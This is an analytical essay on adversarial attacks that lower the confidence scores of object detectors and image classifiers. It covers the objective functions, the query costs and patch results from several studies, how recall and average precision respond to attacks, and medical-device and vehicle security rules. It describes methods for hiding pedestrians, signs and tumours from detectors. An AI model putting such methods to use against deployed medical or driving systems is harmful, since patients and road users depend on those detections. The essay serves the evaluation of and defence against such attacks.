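Pham and colleagues found that an attack can lower a detection's score without removing the detection. They attacked YOLOv8 models of several sizes until 97% of objects were hidden. The attack had to distort the images more when the detector's threshold was lower. In one example image, a detector with a threshold of 0.50 reported nothing after 90 steps, while one with a threshold of 0.25 still reported detections, though inaccurate ones.

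A printed pattern has to work on many images at once, so its designer cannot stop separately for each. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, build the stopping rule into the objective instead:

$$\sum_i \max(S_i + 1,\ 0)^2$$

$S_i$ is the raw sum for candidate $i$ before it is converted into a score. A raw sum of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, and −1 to about 0.27. Any candidate below −1 adds nothing to the objective, so the search works only on candidates that a product might still report. The full objective used in practice averages this term over many images and random changes of view, and adds a small penalty for rough patterns.

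### Duplicate removal and the position of the box

Wu, Lim and colleagues point out that a detector typically generates hundreds or thousands of boxes that overlap one object. The attacker has to lower the score of every box below the threshold, which makes a detector harder to fool than a classifier with a single output.

Overlapping objects take more steps to hide. When a person's box contained an orange's box, the attack by Pham and colleagues took about 580 steps to hide everything at a threshold of 0.50.

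If an attack lowers the scores of all the boxes on an object by the same amount, their order stays the same and duplicate removal keeps the same box. An uneven attack can cause a different kind of miss. Miller and colleagues describe how duplicate removal can delete a well-placed box in favor of a badly placed one with a higher score, even without an attacker. Suppose one box covers the top 85% of a pedestrian and scores 0.90, and another covers only the top 45% and scores 0.60. Their overlap is about 0.53, so duplicate removal with an overlap limit of 0.5 keeps the larger box and deletes the smaller. Now suppose a patch on the torso lowers the larger box's score to 0.55 but the smaller one's only to 0.58. Duplicate removal then keeps the smaller box and deletes the larger. The smaller box overlaps the pedestrian by 0.45, which is too little to count as a correct detection, so the test records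 a miss even though both scores were above 0.5. Lowering the score threshold would not help, because the larger box would still be deleted. *AdROD* uses an overlap limit of 0.4 for duplicate removal, which deletes more boxes and can allow more errors of this kind.

Yong and colleagues found that their infrared attack mainly lowered scores and did little to move the boxes. Liang and colleagues tested several detectors, counting only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch, so that covering part of the body would not in itself count as a successful attack. YOLO11s failed on 78.3% of those images, reporting no box in 72.8% and a box that landed on neither the person nor the patch in the other 5.5%.

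Box positions were less stable on street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, which the patches had not been optimised for. There RT-DETRv2, a transformer-based detector, produced no box in 61.2% of images and a box in the wrong place in 19.2%.

Some newer vision-language models write box coordinates as ordinary text and attach no confidence score. One of these, Qwen3-VL-2B, failed on 20.1% of the attacked images, and every failure was a box in the wrong place. An attacker can't push a score below a threshold in a system built on this model, but the operator also can't respond to an attack by lowering the threshold.

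### Attacks on confidence that keep the label correct

Research on image classifiers shows the same effect more clearly, because the attacker can require the label to stay the same. A classifier gives each possible label a probability and outputs the most probable one. Its confidence is the probability of that label. An attack can lower the confidence without changing the label, so anyone who monitors only accuracy won't notice it.

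Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built such an attack for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attack takes one gradient step that lowers the classifier's confidence if its prediction is right and raises that confidence if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

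An attacker with full knowledge of the EfficientNetB0 network changed pixel brightness by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.3 levels out of 255). Accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong after the attack. The attack scrambles how the network ranks predictions by confidence, which is more damaging than lowering every score together.

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that attacks on confidence need smaller changes to an image than ordinary attacks do. An ordinary attack has to push the image across the boundary between two labels, while an attack on confidence only has to move it closer to the boundary. They note as a weakness that the attacker has to know the correct label of every image. That is an obstacle to a large-scale attack, but not to someone who wants to hide one known tumour or pedestrian.

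Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study the lowering of confidence by itself. They minimise the gap between the probability of the predicted label $k$ and that of its closest rival, on condition that the predicted label stays the same:

$$\min_{x'}\ \Big[\,p_k(x') - \max_{j \ne k} p_j(x')\,\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x') = \hat y(x)$$

The black-box version needs only the model's output probabilities. Against a ResNet-50 classifier of German traffic signs, it lowered average confidence from 98.0% to 59.1%, using about 198 queries per image on average. Accuracy remained 97.2%. A driving system that acted only on signs recognised with at least 90% confidence would have ignored many signs that the classifier still labelled correctly.

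They also compared how many queries it takes to lower and to raise confidence. They selected images on which the classifier was about 90% confident and tried to move that figure by ten percentage points each way:

| Classifier and images | Average queries to lower | Average queries to raise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 39.4 | 225.6 |
| ResNet, German traffic signs | 11.7 | 98.5 |
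| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 883.7 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 264.7 | 700.7 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | 31.0 | 235.3 |

Lowering the confidence score took fewer queries than raising it in every case. Part of the gap comes from the probability scale, which compresses differences near 100%. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, going from 90% to 80% is a change of 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% is a change of 2.4. The comparison is fairer for images that start at 80% confidence, and lowering still took fewer queries for those, with 9.2 against 18.6 for the ResNet on traffic signs. This is bad for manufacturers because the easier direction is the one that causes missed detections.

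Existing detectors of adversarial images also did worse against these attacks. On the traffic signs, SpectralDefense had an area under the ROC curve of 99.1 out of 100 (50 is guessing) against the standard black-box attack and 83.0 against the version that only lowers confidence.

These results all concern classifiers. They apply most naturally to a detector where "pedestrian" can remain the best label for a box even after its score falls below the threshold. They apply less well to a triage product that gives each scan a single score. If the product flags every scan that scores 0.014372 or more, pushing a score below that threshold changes its only decision, so the attacker loses the advantage of staying inside the decision boundary.

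The detector attacks by Pham and colleagues and by Yong and colleagues are similar to these, but neither objective requires the box or the class to stay the same. In their experiments, a box that stays in place is a side effect, so someone has to check for it afterwards.

### Why a lowered score acts like a raised threshold

Suppose a test set contains $n$ real objects. Let $s_i$ be the highest score among the well-placed candidates for object $i$ after duplicate removal, or zero if there are none. Clean recall at threshold $t$ is the share of objects that score at least $t$:

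$$R(t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : s_i \ge t\,\}$$

If an attack lowers every one of these scores by the same amount $d$, the system reports object $i$ only when $s_i - d \ge t$. That is the same condition as $s_i \ge t + d$, so

$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) = R(t + d)$$

If the attack instead multiplies every score by a factor $k$ between 0 and 1, the condition $k s_i \ge t$ is the same as $s_i \ge t/k$, so

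$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) = R(t/k)$$

In the earlier table of street images, the five pedestrians score 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.63 and 0.37, so recall at 0.5 is 80%. Subtracting 0.2 from each score leaves three above 0.5, and recall drops to 60%, which is also the clean recall at 0.7. A manufacturer that has plotted recall at every threshold can therefore read the effect of any uniform attack from the plot, without running the attack.

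K223240, the FDA clearance of Annalise's brain-scan software, lists three thresholds for subarachnoid haemorrhage on thin slices. At the lowest threshold, 0.014372, sensitivity without an attack is 98.0%. The next threshold, 0.060162, is about 4.2 times as high and has a sensitivity of 93.9%. An attack that divided every positive scan's score by about 4.2 would therefore reduce sensitivity at the lowest threshold from 98.0% to 93.9%, and the program would miss 9 of the 147 bleeds instead of 3.

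A hospital that uses a threshold of 0.060162 has a smaller margin. The highest threshold, 0.082652, is only about 1.37 times as high, so dividing the scores by 1.37 would lower sensitivity from 93.9% to 89.8% and raise the number of missed bleeds from 9 to 15. An attacker would have to subtract about 0.022 from the scores, compared with about 0.046 in the first case.

A 4.2-fold reduction is modest for scores this small. If the program computes its score from a raw sum in the usual way, lowering a scan's score from 0.060162 to 0.014372 takes a drop of about 1.5 in that sum, well under the 4.8 in the invented linear example. That doesn't show that Annalise's program would be as easy to attack as the one in that example.

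The attack also leaves the product performing worse than it would at its higher published threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.014372 to 0.060162 lowers sensitivity by about four points but raises specificity by about seven, from 89.4% to 96.5%. An attacker who alters only the positive scans causes the same loss of sensitivity but leaves specificity at 89.4%. Because the number of false alarms stays the same, the hospital can't tell from it that anything has changed.

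These calculations are illustrations, not predictions, because the summary contains no scores for individual scans. It shows that 132 of the 147 bleeds scored at least 0.082652, but those scores could be just above that value or close to 1. If many are just above it, a slightly stronger attack would make the detector miss many more bleeds. If most are near 1, an attack would have to lower the scores much further to do the same.

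Real attacks are not uniform either. A gradient step moves some images much more than others, and a patch has different effects at different distances. A more general description gives each object its own largest possible drop, $D_i$, within the attacker's perturbation budget:

$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : s_i - D_i \ge t\,\}$$

An object stays detected only if its original score exceeds the threshold by at least $D_i$, the amount the attack lowers that score. If no $D_i$ is larger than $d$, recall under attack cannot fall below $R(t+d)$, the recall when every score drops by $d$. This lower limit is useful only if someone can establish $d$. The average drop in a set of tests is not enough, because some scores will have dropped further.

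### Why average precision can miss the damage

AP depends on how the candidates rank by score, so an attack can leave AP perfect while a product with a fixed threshold detects nothing. In an invented test, ten pedestrians score 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The detector also produces three false candidates, a signpost at 0.25, a shadow at 0.22 and a litter bin at 0.20. The attacker alters only the pedestrians, so the false candidates keep their scores.

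| | Pedestrians' scores | Recall at 0.5 | AP, all candidates | AP, only candidates at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.60 to 0.98 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores halved | 0.30 to 0.49 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Scores divided by five | 0.12 to 0.196 | 0% | 0.60 | 0 |

Halving the pedestrians' scores puts all ten below 0.5, so the product reports none of them. They still rank above the signpost, so AP stays at 1.00. Dividing the original scores by five pushes them below all three false candidates. The first pedestrian is now fourth, where precision is 1/4, and the last is thirteenth, where it is 10/13. Averaging the ten precisions gives an AP of about 0.60.

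For a product with its threshold at 0.5, both attacks are equally bad, but they differ in how many false alarms a lower threshold would bring. After the first attack, a threshold of 0.28 would find all ten people with no false alarms. After the second, finding all ten would require a threshold of 0.12, which would also let in the three false candidates. A real test set has far more than three false candidates at such low scores.

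The last column of the table shows the effect of discarding candidates below a cut-off such as 0.5 before computing AP, as some researchers do. The resulting AP falls when an attack pushes scores below the cut-off, even if the ranking is intact. Yong and colleagues criticise earlier work for this because it exaggerates the loss of AP. They are right if AP is meant to measure ranking, but for a product with a threshold of 0.5, the truncated figure is closer to what users would experience.

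In their results, the average score could fall much more than AP. They attacked about 120 pedestrians on whom the detector had been most confident, so AP was 1.0 before the attack. Against the older detector YOLOv3, one of their simplest shapes lowered the average score by 0.32 and AP by only 0.003. A much larger shape lowered the average score by 0.78 and AP by 0.25. With their standard settings, AP fell only to 0.91 on YOLOv3, but to 0.30 on RetinaNet and 0.21 on Faster R-CNN. They attribute the small drop in AP on YOLOv3 to how YOLO models behave, not to a weak attack.

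An AP near zero, as in the results of Yahn and colleagues, rules out a harmless uniform shift in scores, unless the test discarded low-scoring candidates first. It doesn't show whether well-placed boxes fell below false ones in the ranking or whether boxes disappeared or moved. The average score on real objects helps only partly, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every object scores at the threshold, or that half score near 1 and half near 0. *ARMOR* also reports the spread of the scores, which helps distinguish these two cases.

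### Splitting misses into lost and low-scoring candidates

Someone who wants to know which misses a lower threshold could recover needs two thresholds. One is the operating threshold $t$. The other is a floor $u$, the lowest score at which the product would still be usable given its false alarms. Misses under attack then divide as follows:

$$1 - R_{\text{attack}}(t) = \underbrace{\big[\,1 - R_{\text{attack}}(u)\,\big]}_{\text{candidate lost}} + \underbrace{\big[\,R_{\text{attack}}(u) - R_{\text{attack}}(t)\,\big]}_{\text{candidate below threshold}}$$

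The calculation requires only recall at two thresholds under the same attack, which most research groups could report with little extra work. If duplicate removal has deleted a well-placed box, as in the example with the patch on the torso, the miss counts as a lost candidate because changing the threshold cannot restore the box.

Yong and colleagues provide the numbers for one physical test. A person carried their heat-blocking shape while walking towards an infrared camera, from 45 metres away to 15. The researchers recorded how often the person escaped YOLOv3 at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting one figure from the next shows where the scores of the missed detections lay:

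| Distance | Missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Score below 0.1 | Score from 0.1 to 0.3 | Score from 0.3 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 11% | 49% | 28% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 4% | 12% | 15% |

At the longest distances, the detector missed the person every time at a threshold of 0.5, but it still had a candidate scoring at least 0.1 in 90% of cases and at least 0.3 in 8%. The same misses are therefore mostly low-scoring candidates if the floor is set at 0.1, and mostly lost ones if it is set at 0.3. Which floor is appropriate depends on how many false alarms the camera system would raise at 0.1, which the test did not measure.

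Liang and colleagues report similar results for Grounding DINO Tiny, which detects whatever a text prompt describes. With patches digitally placed on people, it failed on 63.6% of images at a threshold of 0.3 but on only 4.5% at 0.1. Roughly nine in ten of the images it failed on at 0.3 therefore still had a usable box at a lower score. In 14.2% of all images, the detector failed at 0.3 because it reported a box in the wrong place. Since only 4.5% of images still failed at 0.1, most of these must also have had a well-placed box scoring between 0.1 and 0.3.

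That result somewhat overstates the benefit of the lower threshold. Liang and colleagues count a success if any reported box lands on the person, and they don't penalize extra boxes elsewhere. A car that had to act on every box scoring 0.1 would perform worse because of them.

Researchers who work on lidar, which maps its surroundings with laser pulses, have begun to report both removed detections and lowered confidence. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar detectors, counts an object as removed if no predicted box overlaps it by at least 0.7, and separately examines how much confidence the surviving objects lose. This requirement is strict, so an object can count as removed when its box has only shifted. A camera study that used the same limit would count more candidates as lost than one that used 0.5, even if the detector's output were identical.

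## The view that attackers fall outside the claim

A manufacturer can accept that attacks lower confidence scores and still stand by its 94% figure, because the figure describes the product in its intended use, on images like those normally taken in a hospital or on a road. People who hold this view treat attackers as a security problem. They expect the manufacturer to keep attackers away from the images with access control, to catch altered files with integrity checks, and to have a response plan for when both fail.

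### What a test set can estimate

Sensitivity is an estimate from a sample. If the test scans resemble the scans that the product will meet later, the share of diseased cases it flags in the test is a good guide to the share it will flag in use. For a diseased case $x$ drawn from the population of patients $P$, with confidence score $s(x)$ and operating threshold $t$, the quantity being estimated is

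$$R(t) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,s(x) \ge t\,]$$

An attacker doesn't draw cases at random. They take one case and search for the altered version with the lowest score, so recall under the strongest possible attack is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(t) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\Big[\min_{x' \in B(x)} s(x') \ge t\Big]$$

$B(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that the perturbation budget allows. Testing more unaltered scans narrows the uncertainty about $R(t)$ but gives almost no information about the minimum over $B(x)$. Someone also has to choose the budget, and facts about the patients can't determine what it should be.

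A worst-case figure could mislead buyers about ordinary use. Suppose a product finds 94% of tumours normally and 10% under attack, and attackers alter one positive scan in 10,000 (all figures here are invented). Its average sensitivity is then 93.99%. Attackers would have to alter about one positive scan in 84 to lower the average by one percentage point. Suppose a rival product finds 88% normally and 40% under attack. A hospital that chose the rival for its worst-case figure, and was never attacked, would miss six more tumours in every 100 than it would have with the first product.

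The weak point in this arithmetic is the attack rate. FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), accepts that nobody can work out the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Not knowing how much weight to give attacks is a good reason to keep them out of the sensitivity figure, but a manufacturer also can't show that the attack rate is low.

### Security rules for medical devices

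In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Many AI-enabled devices will meet that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Manufacturers of cyber devices must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the software components in the product. They must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. These duties took effect for new submissions on March 29, 2023. FDA cleared Annalise's brain-scan program five days later, but the program's file number shows that the submission dates from 2022, so the duties probably did not apply.

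FDA treats cybersecurity as part of device safety, and its reviewers consider a product's protections when deciding on a 510(k). The review therefore covers attackers, even though the published sensitivity doesn't account for them. FDA recommends two risk assessments, one for safety and one for security. Safety engineers normally estimate how likely a failure is. Nobody can do that for attacks, so security engineers rate exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness, and that rating can't be averaged into a sensitivity figure.

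The guidance recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume an adversary who can alter, drop or replay the data passing through them. For a triage program, that adversary could change a CT scan on its way from the scanner. A digital signature computed at the scanner would expose the change, no matter how the attacker chose the pixels. The best argument for the security approach is that a signature check works just as well against an attack nobody has invented yet, whereas recall measured under attack applies to the attacks someone tried.

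FDA names evasion attacks in the cybersecurity part of its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices. It suggests defending against them with strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns, and with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so a product trained this way might have to advertise, for example, 91% instead of 94%. FDA wants manufacturers to explain how they handled that trade-off.

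The draft's minimum tests are less well suited to evasion. Manufacturers should carry out fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. An adversarial scan is a well-formed file, so passing a fuzz test may reveal nothing about how the software handles one. Penetration testers might reach the images, but they would not necessarily measure how many tumours the software misses as a result. The cybersecurity part of the draft doesn't call for measuring sensitivity under attack, and the evidence it does call for goes in a different section of the submission from the performance results.

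### Security rules for vehicles

The vehicle industry separates safety from security more sharply. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. It covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO began studying a working draft of a new edition in July 2026, and the listed scope keeps both exclusions.

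Engineers have relied on this boundary when arguing that a detector is safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. It leaves out all security concerns because ISO 21448, then a draft, excluded antagonistic attacks. Even if sound, the safety case therefore does not show whether the system would detect a pedestrian wearing an adversarial pattern.

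Two other documents cover security. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a legal requirement in countries that apply it, requires manufacturers to run a management system for cyber risks. ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard, and *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it as closely aligned with the regulation. But ISO/SAE 21434 concerns how a company manages risk during development. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) points out that specific attacks are outside the standard's scope, so a company could follow it without testing its detector against a printed patch.

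That paper still goes on to apply the ISO 21448 process to sensor attacks. Engineers who follow the standard already ask what happens when a sensor performs poorly, and the paper extends that question to attacked sensors. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that researchers usually class adversarial examples as cybersecurity, but it too connects them to ISO 21448, arguing that they bear on all the standard's main open problems, including the unexplained behaviour of neural networks.

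### A certification framework that leaves defences out

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, contains the most developed version of the scope argument. Its main example is a camera system that works out an aircraft's position on a runway. Under the framework, developers should build models whose internal variables have a clear meaning and add checks that catch errors while the system runs.

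Valentin concludes that attacks could be catastrophic if an adversary exists, but argues that a certifier need not require any defence otherwise. Developers assume that a network's training examples are independent draws from one distribution. An adversarial example is carefully built to violate that assumption, so it should almost never occur by accident. Where there is an adversary, Valentin would first restrict access to the model's internals, its training data and the sensor.

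Developers might also offer a formal defence, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the output for a given image. Valentin would leave such proofs out of certification requirements for now, for three reasons:

- **Coverage.** If each of $d$ input values runs from 0 to 1 and the proof allows a change of 0.1 either way, it covers at most $0.2^d$ of all possible inputs. With only ten values, that is about one ten-millionth.
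- **Relevance.** A limit on the change to each pixel is mathematically convenient, but it describes neither natural disturbances nor a sticker.
- **Computation.** In a 2021 competition between verification programs, the colour photographs in one benchmark measured 32 by 32 pixels, and the permitted change was one brightness level in 255. The network was ten to a thousand times smaller than those in normal use.

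The coverage argument is the weakest, because nearly all possible inputs are noise and a hospital needs protection only around the scans it takes. Valentin partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that real images also occupy a tiny share of the space. The relevance argument is much stronger, because a proof about faint changes to every pixel does not cover a large change to a few. The computational limits date from 2021, and Valentin explicitly makes the recommendation for the time being.

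Valentin also considers empirical defences, such as adversarial training, which come without a proof. These may help, but Valentin sees no obvious level of robustness that a certifier could require in general, and so would leave such defences to developers.

### RAND's field test

Lab attacks may also be hard to carry out in practice. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2022) examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable vehicle from US military surveillance. It cites a review by Gilmer and colleagues (2018), which concluded that many of the threat models in the research literature were unrealistic or contrived.

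The RAND researchers' main experiment used a Jeep driven through desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, which favored the attacker. The patches cut detection almost to zero when added digitally to the detectors' own image collections, but worked only at close range when printed and fixed to the Jeep. In one example from 100 feet, the detector split the Jeep into two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

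They add that, at 30 frames per second, a detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds even if a patch fooled it in 99% of frames. The calculation optimistically assumes that errors in neighbouring frames are independent. It also suits surveillance much better than driving. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so one correct detection in that time could easily come too late for a pedestrian.

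The distance limit doesn't apply to roads either. A vehicle camera has to recognise pedestrians and signs tens of metres away, and the infrared shape tested by Yong and colleagues still worked at about 45 metres with a detection threshold of 0.5. The RAND result is therefore weak evidence about cars, though it is good evidence about aerial surveillance.

Zhang and colleagues left digital attacks out of their assessment because an enemy who can change pixels inside a military network has already broken in and could do worse. This reasoning applies less well to hospitals, because staff would probably notice if an intruder deleted a scan, whereas a tumour that scores just below the threshold leaves no sign that anything went wrong. The RAND researchers acknowledge a similar difficulty, since attacks that cause missed detections are designed to go unnoticed.

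One of their smaller experiments weakens Valentin's advice to restrict access to the model, because secrecy gave the model little protection. They trained a simple image classifier to 73% accuracy and attacked it with different amounts of inside knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge cut accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither the design nor the training data still cut it to 18%. The classifier was small and the images were tiny, so the numbers will differ elsewhere.

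### A sticker on a road sign

Suppose someone puts a printed sticker on a stop sign, and a car's detector scores the sign at 0.4 instead of 0.9. Access control can't block this attack, because the attacker hasn't logged in to anything. The image also passes an integrity check, because the sticker was on the sign before the camera captured it and no one has changed the image since. A check for unusual inputs might catch the sticker, but plenty of harmless signs have stickers too.

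It is also unclear which vehicle rule applies. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, but the camera and computer are working as designed, so a manufacturer could argue that the sticker is not a cyber threat. ISO 21448 might then cover it as a weakness in the detector's performance, unless the sticker counts as feature abuse. That exception may not apply, because the person who placed the sticker was not using the car. A regulator could read either document more broadly, but until one does, a safety team and a security team could each reasonably believe that the other is responsible for the sticker.

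Valentin's own table of attacks has the same gap. It lists a way to prevent nearly every combination of attacker knowledge and method, but for an attacker who can query the model and alter physical objects, the only entry is "feasible".

Defenders of the scope argument can answer that vandals don't need machine learning. Anyone can cover a stop sign with a bag or saw through the post, and nobody expects a detector's recall figure to include missing signs. This is fair up to a point, but a bag hides the sign from every driver, so someone will soon report it. A sticker that affects only software could stay up for weeks because people still see a normal stop sign. If the detector misses the sign, an attentive driver may well stop in time, but a driverless car has no such backup.

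They can also argue that the manufacturer should respond to attacks as they appear. In simulated radar images, the RAND researchers added small reflectors to vehicles, which cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining on such images brought it back to 56%. That is an impressive recovery from a known attack, but someone first has to discover that the detector is missing objects.

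A third reply is to write the exclusion into the claim. The label of a triage product already has to list situations that may reduce its performance, and a manufacturer could easily add deliberately altered images to that list. This would make the claim more honest, but a hospital still would not know how much performance might drop.

The scope argument is right about what the 94% figure means. Its further assumption that security measures deal with everything the figure leaves out is much more convincing for a scan signed at the scanner than for a street that anyone can alter.

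### Evidence that would count against the view

The strongest evidence against this view would be that ordinary posters, clothes or shadows often lower scores as much as designed patterns do. Those failures would need no adversary, and a representative test should have included them. The 2025 review of automated driving suggests a related test, which would use universal adversarial examples (single patterns that work on many images) to imitate bad weather and sensor faults. If a detector's results on those patterns predicted its failures in real rain or fog, engineers could no longer leave adversarial testing to the security team.

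For vehicles, another informative result would be a cheap printed pattern, made without inside knowledge, that kept unmodified production cars from braking in time. If such patterns repeatedly failed in realistic tests on commercial vehicles, that would support the RAND researchers' scepticism, at least for the cars tested.

In medicine, the strength of this argument depends largely on whether hospitals use the protections it relies on and how easily an intruder can reach the images. A manufacturer that cites integrity checks should be able to demonstrate them by altering one pixel of a signed scan and showing that its software rejects the file.

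## The view that claims must be measured under attack

A hospital runs its triage software at one threshold and relies on the sensitivity the manufacturer measured there. If a change too faint to see can push the scores of most positive scans below that threshold, the hospital would want to know, but the published figure doesn't show it. On this view, the manufacturer should also publish the sensitivity under attack at the same threshold.

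The figure measured under attack supplements the everyday figure. A hospital that sees both is unlikely to buy a product with poor everyday sensitivity just because it does well under attack. The manufacturer also doesn't have to estimate how often attacks happen, just as a crash-test rating describes what happens in a stated kind of crash without estimating how likely a driver is to have one.

### Who would want to lower a score

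The people with most to gain from altering images may already handle them as part of their job, so access controls meant for intruders may not stop them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, using American medical billing as their example. Insurers use software to approve claims, and some doctors shape their records to suit it. The Endocrine Society's website, for instance, recommended that doctors treating patients with obesity bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as hypertension, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably refuse a claim for the syndrome. Each code is accurate, but the doctor chooses the combination to influence the insurer's decision. Finlayson and colleagues expect the same pressure to affect images once insurers demand them as proof.

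Most of the imaging examples in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) involve raising a score, as when a dermatologist makes a harmless mole look malignant so that the insurer pays to remove it. Two involve lowering one. In the first, a hypothetical insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever software confirms diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, so it adds noise to mildly positive images and fewer patients qualify. In the second, a company testing a cancer drug alters the scans taken after treatment so that the software measures less tumour. Mild cases are the obvious target for the insurer because their scores are probably close to the threshold already, and because specialists disagree about them, which would make tampering hard for a reviewer to prove.

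Substituting a healthy person's scan would be simpler than altering the patient's own, but retinal images and X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints, and software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial change preserves those individual features. Finlayson and colleagues recommend storing a hash of each image at capture, which would expose changes made afterwards but not a patterned patch stuck to the camera lens.

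In 2019, Finlayson knew of no advanced adversarial attack in health care. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, calls attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about medical machine learning, worries more about software being used on patients unlike those in its training data, and doubts that many people would hack a diagnosis to hurt someone. The FAQ also recommends attacks as a way to assess a model's worst-case performance on unfamiliar data, which would be useful even if nobody ever attacked a hospital.

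The *Science* article also opposes keeping vulnerable software off the market until it is robust, because the delay might do more harm than good. Requiring a second figure is a much milder demand, since the product can still be sold. The buyer also learns how much robustness the designers traded for accuracy, or accuracy for robustness.

### Judging a detector at the threshold it uses

Recall under attack means little unless the test uses the product's own threshold. Average precision can stay perfect while a product with a fixed threshold reports no detections, as the halved-scores example showed. Researchers at Five AI, a British self-driving software company, object to average precision even when there is no attacker.

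Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, point out that AP favours detectors that output many low-scoring boxes. Photographs in the COCO validation set contain 7.3 objects on average, yet one standard detector, ATSS, returned 86.4 boxes per photograph. AP is highest with no threshold at all, so it can't help anyone choose one. They prefer the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which counts the mistakes in what the system reports:

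$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + \sum_{i \in TP} e_i}{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + N_{TP}}, \qquad e_i = \frac{1 - \text{IoU}_i}{1 - \tau}$$

$N_{FP}$, $N_{FN}$ and $N_{TP}$ are the numbers of false alarms, missed objects and correct detections. $\text{IoU}_i$ is the overlap between a correct box and its object, and $\tau$ is the smallest overlap that counts as correct. A false alarm or a miss counts as an error of 1, and a correct box counts as an error between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it fits.

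If every correct box in the earlier table of five street images overlaps its pedestrian by 0.8, and $\tau = 0.5$, each correct box adds 0.4 to the numerator of LRP. At a score threshold of 0.5 there are four correct boxes, one false alarm and one miss, so LRP is 3.6/6, or 0.60. If an attacker lowers pedestrian D's score from 0.63 to 0.49, LRP rises to 0.70 while AP stays at 0.90.

LRP was lowest at a threshold of about 0.30 for ATSS and about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, so a test that set both to 0.5 would suit neither. Oksuz and colleagues later built a broader test of what they call self-aware detectors. Such a detector must reject images that contain none of the objects it was trained to detect, find objects in ordinary and corrupted images, and give scores that match the quality of its boxes. The overall score, detection awareness quality, is a harmonic mean, so one weak part lowers it sharply.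 The best detector scored 43.5% on everyday photographs and 44.7% on driving scenes.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that the study's Faster R-CNN version missed 58.1% of objects in driving images from a new dataset, although about 87% of its detections were correct. The researchers had chosen its thresholds on images from the original dataset, and the test involved no attack.

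Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found a related fault in how researchers test calibration, the match between a detector's confidence and its actual performance. The most common protocol measures calibration on boxes scoring at least 0.30, but measures AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The two results therefore describe different sets of boxes, and no product would output both sets. The ranking of detectors also depends on the threshold. RS R-CNN had the worst calibration of five detectors at 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

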